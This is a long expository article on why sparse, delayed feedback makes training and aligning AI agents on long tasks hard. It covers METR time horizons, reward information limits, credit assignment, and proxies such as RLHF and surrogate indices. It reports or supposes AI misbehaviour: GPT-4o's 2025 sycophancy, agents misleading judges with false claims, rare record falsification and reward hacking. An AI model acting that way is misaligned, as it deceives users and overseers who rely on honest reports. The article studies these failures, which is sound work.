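# Long-horizon tasks and the problem of sparse feedback on delayed consequences

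## What a long horizon is, and why training depends on seeing results

A long-horizon task has many steps, or a lot of time, between the first action and the finished result. Writing a single function is a short task, while building a software system and keeping it running for a year is a long one. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding results. As tasks lengthen, results arrive later and less often, chance affects them more, and sometimes nobody sees them before the developer has to decide what to train next. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because many alignment methods also rely on someone checking what the system did. It is an open question whether a method that works on hour-long tasks also works on month-long ones.

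### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by letting it act and scoring what happens. At each step the agent is in a state, which for a coding agent means the current files and everything it has read and written so far. It then takes an action, such as running a command. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. In a language model, the network is the policy, and training changes its weights. A reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward, and its trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions.

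Training tries to raise the return, a discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here n is the number of steps, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away about 0.004% as much.

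In policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, the agent attempts a task many times. The algorithm computes the return of each attempt, then adjusts the weights so that actions from high-return attempts become more likely and actions from low-return attempts less likely. The return does not identify which action made the difference. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder with every extra step. The algorithm also cannot compute a return without a reward, so an attempt whose result nobody has seen cannot improve the policy.

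### Four quantities called "horizon"

People use the word "horizon" for at least four different quantities, and a task can score high on one and low on another.

A task's horizon is its length, measured by the time a skilled human would need to complete it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, instead measures it by the number of sequential decisions or actions.

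Episode length is the number of steps an agent takes, or the number of tokens it processes, in one attempt. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Episode length doesn't have to closely match the time a human would take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

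In training, a reward influences the choice of an earlier action only if it arrives within a certain number of steps, called the optimisation horizon. Designers set this horizon through the discount factor γ and where they end the episode. With a γ of 0.99, it is only a few hundred steps, even if the episode runs for 10,000.

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment someone can judge its consequences.

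Suppose a shop asks an agent to design the database for its orders. A skilled engineer would need an hour, so the task horizon is one hour. The agent takes 90 actions, which is the episode length. The trainer gives one reward at the end and sets γ to 1, so the optimisation horizon is also 90 actions. The design stores each customer's address once, has every order point to it, and passes all the tests. Two years later the shop needs to know where it sent an old order, and finds that the address was overwritten when the customer moved house. The feedback delay on this one-hour task is two years. Even with γ set to 1, the reward could not reflect the flaw, because the episode ended long before the flaw showed.

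A long task can also have quick feedback. Writing a formal proof might take a mathematician a month, but a proof-checking program can accept or reject each line within seconds.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's length from long context and long-term memory, which people confuse with it in casual use. Long context is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the ability of the system around the model to keep information from one step or session to a later one. An agent can complete a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes, though it risks losing a detail it needs. A large amount of work doesn't necessarily make a task long either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could split them up and work in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex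 system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### What feedback covers, and how it fails

Outcome-based feedback is reward that depends on the result of the whole attempt, while process-based feedback depends on a judgement of the individual steps. For the shop's database, an outcome-based reward might depend on whether the finished system passes its tests, or on whether it still serves the shop after two years. A process-based reward might come from an experienced engineer who reads each design decision and marks the shared address field as a mistake. The engineer can do this the same afternoon, but the reward is only as good as the engineer's judgement. Two years of use would show whether the design works without anyone needing to understand it, but the trainer would have to wait that long for the result.

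Chen and colleagues report that, across the research they survey, a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as the task grows, and researchers respond by creating denser, step-level signals. They also warn that the step-level signals used for training and those used for evaluation may rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an error in those assumptions would corrupt the training, and the evaluation would fail to detect it.

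Feedback can fall short in four ways:

- Slow feedback arrives long after the action, as with the address field that causes no trouble for two years.
- Sparse feedback arrives rarely in relation to the number of actions. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses the same point at every step until it first happens to reach the top.
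- Noisy feedback depends on much besides the agent's action: an agent that sets prices may have a record month because a competitor closed.
- Absent feedback never reaches the trainer at all. If an agent advises a firm to stay out of a market and the firm stays out, nobody learns what entering would have brought.

Running more attempts averages out noise, and waiting solves the problem of slow results if there is time to wait, but neither helps when the result is never observed.

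Horizon scalability is the requirement that an alignment method that works on short tasks still works as tasks get longer and their consequences come later. The method may need more resources, but its signal must still rank good conduct above bad, early enough for the trainer to act on it. Training on longer attempts must also not teach the agent new ways to go wrong, such as reward hacking (getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want) that works only when several actions are combined. Suppose human reviewers catch 95% of harmful shortcuts in one-hour tasks but 60% in week-long tasks. Their method does not scale with the horizon, even if the agent's scores on the week-long tasks look excellent.

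### How long the tasks now are

METR's time-horizon measurements are the usual answer to how long a task AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

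p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h, at which the agent succeeds half the time, is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted chance is 80%; solving the equation puts it at h divided by 4^(1/b), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1.

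A model may consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

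The table gives 50% horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite of 228 tasks. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026) and date from January, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
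| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

On this suite the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, much shorter than seven months.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". To find the point where an agent's success rate drops to one half, METR needs long tasks that the agent fails, and it had few tasks left that the latest models could not do. In the January data, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the same reasons for the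 very wide interval around Opus 4.6 and does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer, so the 16-hour notice applies to an older set of shorter tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

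Two reanalyses help show how far to trust these numbers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and part of the early climb from GPT-4 was easy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon estimate, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in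 either direction.

Performance on real work is lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a horizon of a working week, if that horizon is taken to describe jobs in general. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, because tasks that a machine can score are tidier than ordinary work. He is probably right about the current level, and METR concedes much of this: its tasks are self-contained, its horizon corresponds to what a newcomer without background knowledge could do in the time, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work than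 when an automatic check scores it. Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the forecasts, but he relies on a few months of one company's estimates, and that company's figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

The gap is wider still where no automatic check exists. METR's November update included judgement tasks, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Either way, the long horizons in the table come from tasks that take humans a long time but whose results a program can check as soon as the agent stops. According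 to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning produced the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The weaker results on judgement tasks are what one would expect if training depends on seeing results, though such tasks are also harder to score fairly, for humans as much as for models.

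## How the training signal weakens as tasks get longer

### How much one reward can teach

If the trainer records only whether an attempt passed or failed, the reward is a single yes or no. When the agent passes with probability p, that answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. H(p) peaks at one bit when p is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. At a success rate of 5% an attempt yields only 0.29 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. An agent that passes 95% of the time also yields 0.29 bits, so tasks that are too easy teach as little as tasks that are too hard.

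In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this ceiling with pre-training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text, so it can learn something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model knows how common each token is. A model that already predicts most text well from context has about 3 bits per token left to learn. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he puts at 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ training tokens and again gets about 3 bits per token.

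In reinforcement learning, the model gets one bit of feedback only after it has produced a whole episode. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a typical episode for models of that period, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a human about an hour and a half, he guesses 1 million output tokens, or at most 0.000001 bits per token. Pre-training provides 3 bits per token, which by these figures is 30,000 times as much as in the shorter episodes and 3 million times as much as in the longer ones. Ord gives a looser range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

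Ord also gives several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. A trainer can give partial credit, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value, because knowing whether the agent succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text in pre-training is of little use to anyone.

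If reinforcement learning provides so little information, its clear success needs explaining. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a narrow range of skills in great depth, but provides too little information to teach a broad range. If he is right, this matters for alignment as well as ability, because good conduct rewarded in long coding tasks might not carry over to long negotiations.

Rare misconduct is an especially hard case. Suppose an agent falsifies a record in one attempt out of 1,000, and a reviewer catches it every time. The reviewer's verdict provides an average of about 0.011 bits of information per attempt. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the agent generates an average of a billion tokens for each falsified record.

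Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more computation in training to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. Ord attributes the rapid progress so far to developers having started from a very low level. A reply from Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), points out that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. A pass-or-fail attempt still provides at most one bit of information, but how much this limit slows training in practice is uncertain.

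### Why parallel attempts don't shorten the wait

A developer with enough computers can make up for thin rewards by running more attempts. Suppose it runs 10,000 at a time, waits for all the results, updates the agent, and starts again. Ignoring the time the update takes, a year of training looks like this:

| Time until the result | Rewards per year | Rounds of learning per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 525,600,000 | 52,560 |
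| One week | 520,000 | 52 |
| One year | 10,000 | 1 |

With 52,560 times as many computers, the developer could collect as many rewards from year-long tasks as from ten-minute ones. Running attempts in parallel solves the sparsity problem but doesn't shorten the delay. Every attempt in a round uses the same version of the agent, so the developer would still get only one round of learning a year.

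The number of rounds matters because much of what an agent learns depends on what it learned before. An agent that always fails to set up a company's accounts never reaches the first tax return, so it learns nothing about filing one from its 10,000 attempts. If a skill takes 50 successive improvements, the developer needs about eight hours with ten-minute tasks, a year with week-long tasks, and 50 years with year-long tasks.

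If the developer started a new batch every day, results would arrive daily after the first year, but each would come from a year-old version of the agent. At the 89-day doubling time that METR measured, the task horizon of the best models grows about 17-fold in a year, so the developer would be correcting the mistakes of a far weaker agent than its current one.

Records of old attempts can partly make up for sparse feedback. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) cites sparse and delayed rewards, along with the cost of running agents, as reasons to learn from trajectories that developers have already collected. When the results of last year's attempts come in, the trainer can look for recorded actions that tended to precede success and make the current agent more likely to take them.

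Learning from old attempts is difficult because a different policy chose the actions in them. A standard correction weights each attempt by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each action, so it can become extreme over a long attempt. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each of 200 recorded actions, the attempt gets a weight of about 17,000 and outweighs almost everything else in the data. Algorithms limit the weights to prevent this, which introduces some bias.

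No correction can provide feedback on actions that nobody took. Two years of records from a shop's database will reveal a flaw in its address field, but they won't show what problems a different design would have caused.

### Finding the action that mattered

Credit assignment is hard even when the reward arrives at once. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) reports that a reasoning model produces about 500 to 30,000 tokens before its answer is marked. An agent typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns, each with its own response from the environment, and often processes 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. One software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per reward.

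A basic policy-gradient method estimates how to change the network's weights from each attempt as

ĝ = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here R is the final reward and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable attempts. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the weights that would make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The sum has one such term for each action, and R − b multiplies them all. If an agent deletes a file it needs on turn 3 and then does 97 sensible things, a failed result pushes down the probability of all its actions with the same weight.

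The method still works on average. Sensible actions also appear in successful attempts, so over many attempts the pushes against them cancel out, while the pushes against deleting the file add up. But the cancellation is slow when a single action makes only a small difference. Suppose one action raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. To detect this with a conventional test, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of attempts needed with the action, and again without it, is

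n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

That makes 78,000 attempts in all, or about eight rounds of 10,000. Those rounds take 80 minutes with ten-minute tasks, eight weeks with week-long tasks, and eight years with year-long tasks. Detecting an action that raises success from 50% to 60% takes only about 385 attempts per arm, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

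Every attempt contains evidence about all the actions in it, and a neural network applies what it learns to similar situations, so training doesn't need a separate test for each action. But the evidence about each action is still noisy, and the noise tends to grow as tasks get longer. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives that the part of the variance that comes from adding up the gradient terms of different turns grows in proportion to the number of turns, under three assumptions: the return depends only weakly on any one action, the gradient terms are roughly uncorrelated, and they are of similar size.

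*Agentic ESOpt* instead proposes randomising the weights once per attempt, rather than making random choices at every turn, and moving the weights towards the versions that did well. This removes the sum over turns, but it doesn't make long tasks easy, since success may still become too rare to guide the search. The paper also does not claim that the total variance stops growing.

With pass-or-fail rewards, noise can grow exponentially relative to the signal as the horizon lengthens, if the chance of success shrinks exponentially. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the variance of an action's measured return can itself grow exponentially with the horizon, but the pass-or-fail rewards they train on have a variance of at most one quarter.

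Jiang and colleagues' analysis of the baseline is more convincing. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline b throughout each attempt. In a long search task, the chance of success jumps after the agent finds the right page and drops after a failed search, so a fixed baseline becomes badly wrong by the middle of the attempt. Jiang's team measured this mismatch and found that it grew as they allowed more turns. In extreme cases, a fixed baseline adds more noise than it removes. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the chance of success at each point. In the team's experiments, PPO was more stable than GRPO but learned more slowly, because the second network had to become accurate first.

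More data can't always solve the problem. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and results may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. For example, a sales agent might phone half its customers and email the rest, guided by some cue that the log doesn't record, and close every sale. Phoning might have worked on everyone and email only on the customers who got one, or the reverse. The log would be the same in both cases, so more entries like these wouldn't show which is true.

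To isolate the effect of an action, a developer can restore the exact situation before it, try both options repeatedly, and compare the average results. This is possible for a coding task in a virtual machine, provided the developer restores the whole machine and not just the text of the conversation. It isn't possible for an interaction with a real customer or a year of a company's operations.

### Does length make outcome feedback hopeless?

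Theorists disagree about how much the signal weakens. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, provided the data cover the relevant situations. Their method starts with a fixed set of past attempts, each with only a total reward. It fits a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. This rule fills in the missing step rewards, and any algorithm that needs them can then use the data.

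For any new policy, the error in its estimated return is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of old attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward rules, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action and how often the old one did. If C stays fixed, a task ten times as long needs up to 1,000 times as many attempts for the same guarantee. That is expensive, but far better than exponential growth.

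The result depends on C staying fixed. Suppose a task has 30 steps with two options at each, and the old data comes from an agent that chose at random. If the state is only the agent's position, each option in each position appears in half of the data, and C is 2. If the state also includes everything the agent has done so far, as it does for a language-model agent that reads its own history, then by the last step each state corresponds to one sequence of earlier choices, which a random agent produces once in about a billion attempts. C is then about a billion, and it doubles with every extra step.

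Jia and colleagues also assume that the total reward is a sum of contributions from individual steps, and that the correct rule is among the candidates. Delivery routing fits their assumptions well because many routes pass through the same junctions, and the total time is the sum of the times on each stretch. Writing a research paper is a poor fit, since hardly any two attempts pass through the same draft and the value of a paragraph depends on the rest of the paper.

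Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that in deep processes the number of attempts needed does grow exponentially. The argument treats each later step as a blur. Suppose a good step and a bad step leave the work in different conditions, and call the statistical difference between those conditions Δ². If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, then after k more steps at most ηᵏΔ² remains. Setting aside a small correction for the error one is willing to tolerate, N results can reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within

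ln(NΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, this critical horizon is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7 it is 32. Doubling the number of results at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. An inspection partway through restarts the count, so a 1,000-step process with a critical horizon of 110 steps would need at least nine inspections.

The mathematics of the decay is standard, but the conclusions drawn from it need care. *The Critical Horizon* is a single-author preprint with several references still blank, and its bound applies to a test that uses only final results. A trainer normally also has the whole trajectory, which the method of Jia and colleagues uses.

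Emadi attributes the conflict with their theorem to C growing exponentially in deep processes. That is correct for agents whose state includes their full history, as in the 30-step example, but it doesn't follow from the blurring that Emadi's own bound relies on. When later steps blur earlier differences, different policies tend to end up in the same conditions, which improves coverage.

The blurring also limits how much an early step can matter. In the example with η = 0.9, a step 110 steps from the end can change the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Such a step is very hard to evaluate, but a mistake there also has almost no effect, at least on the final reward.

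The opposite case is a task in which mistakes are permanent, such as a proof where one false line ruins the result. If the agent makes such a mistake on 1% of steps, an attempt with no mistakes before the last 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, while one with an earlier mistake always fails. A few dozen attempts would reveal the difference. Here η is 0.99, and Emadi's formula puts the critical horizon above 1,100 steps. If the agent makes a fatal mistake on 10% of steps, only about one attempt in 38,000 gets through 100 steps, so the trainer sees almost only failures. Outcome feedback on these tasks is therefore much better for improving an agent that is already reliable than for making an unreliable one reliable.

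For alignment, the worrying steps are those that matter a great deal to people but barely affect the final reward. An agent might leave a security hole open on the second day of a month-long project and still finish the project perfectly. Neither theorem helps in such a case, because collecting more final rewards gives no information about a harm that the reward doesn't measure.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that gather new data as they learn. They give an algorithm for which the number of attempts needed again grows with the cube of the horizon, if some fixed mix of situations could cover everything that the candidate policies might do. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from final rewards grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while step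 rewards make the problem easy. Even a short task can therefore be very hard to learn from its results if the reward depends on its steps in a complicated way.

All of these theorems are stated in terms of attempts rather than days, so even where they guarantee that 10,000 results are enough, the trainer still has to wait for the results.

### Three remedies and their measured gains

Engineers have made modest progress on sparse and noisy rewards. A common problem is that every attempt in a group fails. Each reward R then equals the average b, so R − b in the gradient formula is zero and the agent learns nothing. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) address this by making the training environment more helpful. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggests a next action early in the episode, such as entering the laboratory to look for equipment. In the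 second half, it sometimes adds information about the state of the task later in the episode. The researchers then test the agent without these additions.

Across two small language models and three training algorithms, the average score rose by 2.82 percentage points, with gains between 0.69 and 4.61. Each score is the best from repeated evaluations during training, which probably inflates all the results. The episodes in the pilot study were only 15 steps long, so "long-horizon" here refers to tasks much shorter than a working week.

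The enriched training had a drawback that matters for alignment. On tasks where the user had left out essential information, one of the smaller models scored 34% after the enriched training and 41% after ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues suspect that agents trained with hints become too ready to follow cues and carry on when they should stop and ask. But one of the larger models improved from 27% to 34% on the same tasks.

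Jiang and colleagues' hindsight policy optimisation aims to reduce the noise in the training signal. It uses a separate model to turn each situation and action into a list of numbers, so that differently worded actions with the same purpose get similar lists. It then gives a higher score to actions that resemble those in successful attempts, and adds this score to the usual final reward. Pooling evidence across similar actions reduces the number of attempts needed to tell good actions from bad ones.

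The larger of two models averaged 44.1% on question answering with a search tool, compared with 39.5% when trained with GRPO and 40.5% with PPO. On a text-based crafting game, it reached 93%, compared with 87% with GRPO and 89% with PPO. The extra computation added about 0.8% to training time.

One version compares the agent's actions with a fixed set of successes collected before training, so it can keep learning when every new attempt fails. It did better than the standard version with the smaller model (39.2% against 37.5%) and about equally well with the larger one. The smaller model ended only slightly worse when it learned from the action scores alone, without any new final rewards, which is useful when results are expensive or slow to obtain. But the score measures resemblance to past successes, so if some of those successes relied on a harmful shortcut that nobody noticed, training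 will reinforce the shortcut in similar situations.

Another approach avoids rewards altogether by copying a stronger model. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model to imitate recorded attempts at command-line tasks, and varied how much of each recording it saw. The model solved 29 benchmark tasks at least once in eight tries when trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each recording, but 26 when trained on the first 16,000, which also took 43% longer. Models trained on very short extracts tended to give up too early, while those trained on the longest tended to keep going unnecessarily.

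Choosing which recordings to train on helped more than making them longer. Dang and colleagues first trained on short extracts, then added only the continuations to which the partly trained model already assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts at the 16,000-token length rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight tries rose from 9 to 14. Training with half of the long recordings took 23% less time and still produced 122 successes. The method needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it can't help with tasks that no available system has completed.

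The experiments behind these remedies all use tasks whose results a program can check soon after the agent stops. Better credit assignment would help an agent learn more from the 10,000 rewards from a year of year-long tasks, but the rewards would still arrive once a year. A trainer who can't wait that long needs a signal that doesn't depend on the real result, such as a person's label on each step or a judge's rating of simulated consequences.

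## Judging an action before its consequences are known

A trainer who can't wait for a result can replace it with a prediction, an early measurement or a simulation. The shop's database has a flaw that takes two years to show. An engineer could read the design and predict how well it will hold up. The trainer could count the errors in the first month, assuming that designs with few early errors also last. Or a program could feed the database two years of invented orders and house moves and report what breaks. Each option gives the trainer a reward within weeks, but the reward is only as good as the prediction, the assumption or the invented data.

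### Rating an answer on the spot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences. People rate or compare the chatbot's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The value of advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it, so a judge who rates it immediately is predicting how it will turn out. This is called foresight feedback, while in hindsight feedback the judge rates the advice after seeing real or simulated consequences.

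Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the foresight value of a conversation as the benefit that a person expects, given what they believe when it ends. The conversation itself shapes those beliefs. If F is the benefit the judge expects and V is the benefit the advice will really bring on average, then

F = V + (F − V)

Training on immediate ratings raises F, the judge's estimate of how well an action will turn out. The agent can raise F by giving better advice, which raises the action's actual value, V, or by making the judge more optimistic, which raises F − V. For example, if a shop has no television that meets a customer's needs, no honest answer can lead to a good purchase, but a false claim about one of the televisions immediately raises the customer's expectations.

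Training can exploit only the judge's mistakes that depend on what the agent says or does. If the judge underrates all televisions by the same amount, the ranking of answers stays the same, and random mistakes average out over many ratings. More careful judges help, but an agent with information the judge lacks can still mislead.

OpenAI had a failure of this kind with GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

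OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer strikes them when they read it, before they know how the decision that follows will turn out.

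The checks before release had the same weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial also relied mainly on their immediate reactions. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Chen and colleagues' warning about shared assumptions applies here, because both the training and the trial were based on the assumption that an answer people like at once is a good answer.

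The episode fits the theory well but doesn't prove it. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. The failure was also easy to notice, since the company could see it within two days of release.

Other harms take longer to appear. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that safety evaluations concentrate on single sessions and so miss effects that build up, such as emotional dependence, lost skills, and beliefs that shift a little with each conversation. An evaluator may learn little from a single mention of depressive thoughts but could detect a serious risk from a trend across many sessions. The controlled trials they describe lasted between three and twelve weeks. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction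 heavily. But a developer who waits four weeks for each measurement gets feedback only 13 times a year, and satisfaction after four weeks is only an early sign of how a user will be doing years later.

### Early measurements that stand in for late outcomes

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. Doctors may use tumour size in place of survival, and education researchers may use test scores in place of later earnings. To judge an action this way, a trainer needs its early measurement and past records that link such measurements to late outcomes. The trainer uses both to predict the late outcome, and that prediction is the reward.

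For this to work, the action must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. Statisticians write the condition as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W is the action, Y the late outcome, S the surrogate, and X everything relevant that was known beforehand. In words, once someone knows S and X, learning which action was taken doesn't help them predict Y. The condition also fails if some hidden cause influences both the surrogate and the outcome in a way that makes the past relation between them misleading.

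Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who received a treatment and what the early measurements were, while a separate set of records contains early measurements and late outcomes but not the treatment. The separate records give the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

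which is the average late outcome among people with early measurements s and background x. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index of the treated group minus that of the untreated group. Besides the surrogate condition, this requires the relation between early measurements and late outcomes to be the same in both sets of data.

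They tested the method on a job-training programme in California, for which they had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, and the records of who had received training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The World Bank's Development Impact blog illustrates the prediction step with a simple regression:

Employment after 9 years = a + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + … + b₆Q₆ + e

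Q₁ to Q₆ are employment in each of the first six quarters, b₁ to b₆ are their weights in the prediction, and e is the error. With eighteen months of data, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The index is more precise because it leaves out chance variation in later years that is unrelated to the first six quarters.

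Doctors expected that drugs which suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on more than 1,700 patients at 27 centres between 1986 and 1989, and the drugs increased mortality. They could cause arrhythmias of their own, and suppressing the extra heartbeats did not prevent that harm. A trainer who rewarded a reduction in extra heartbeats would therefore have rewarded the use of drugs that made patients more likely to die.

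Early data alone can't rule out such a route. Athey and colleagues point out that the surrogate condition can't be tested unless a dataset records both the treatment and the late outcome. Testing it therefore requires running at least one experiment until the late outcome is known.

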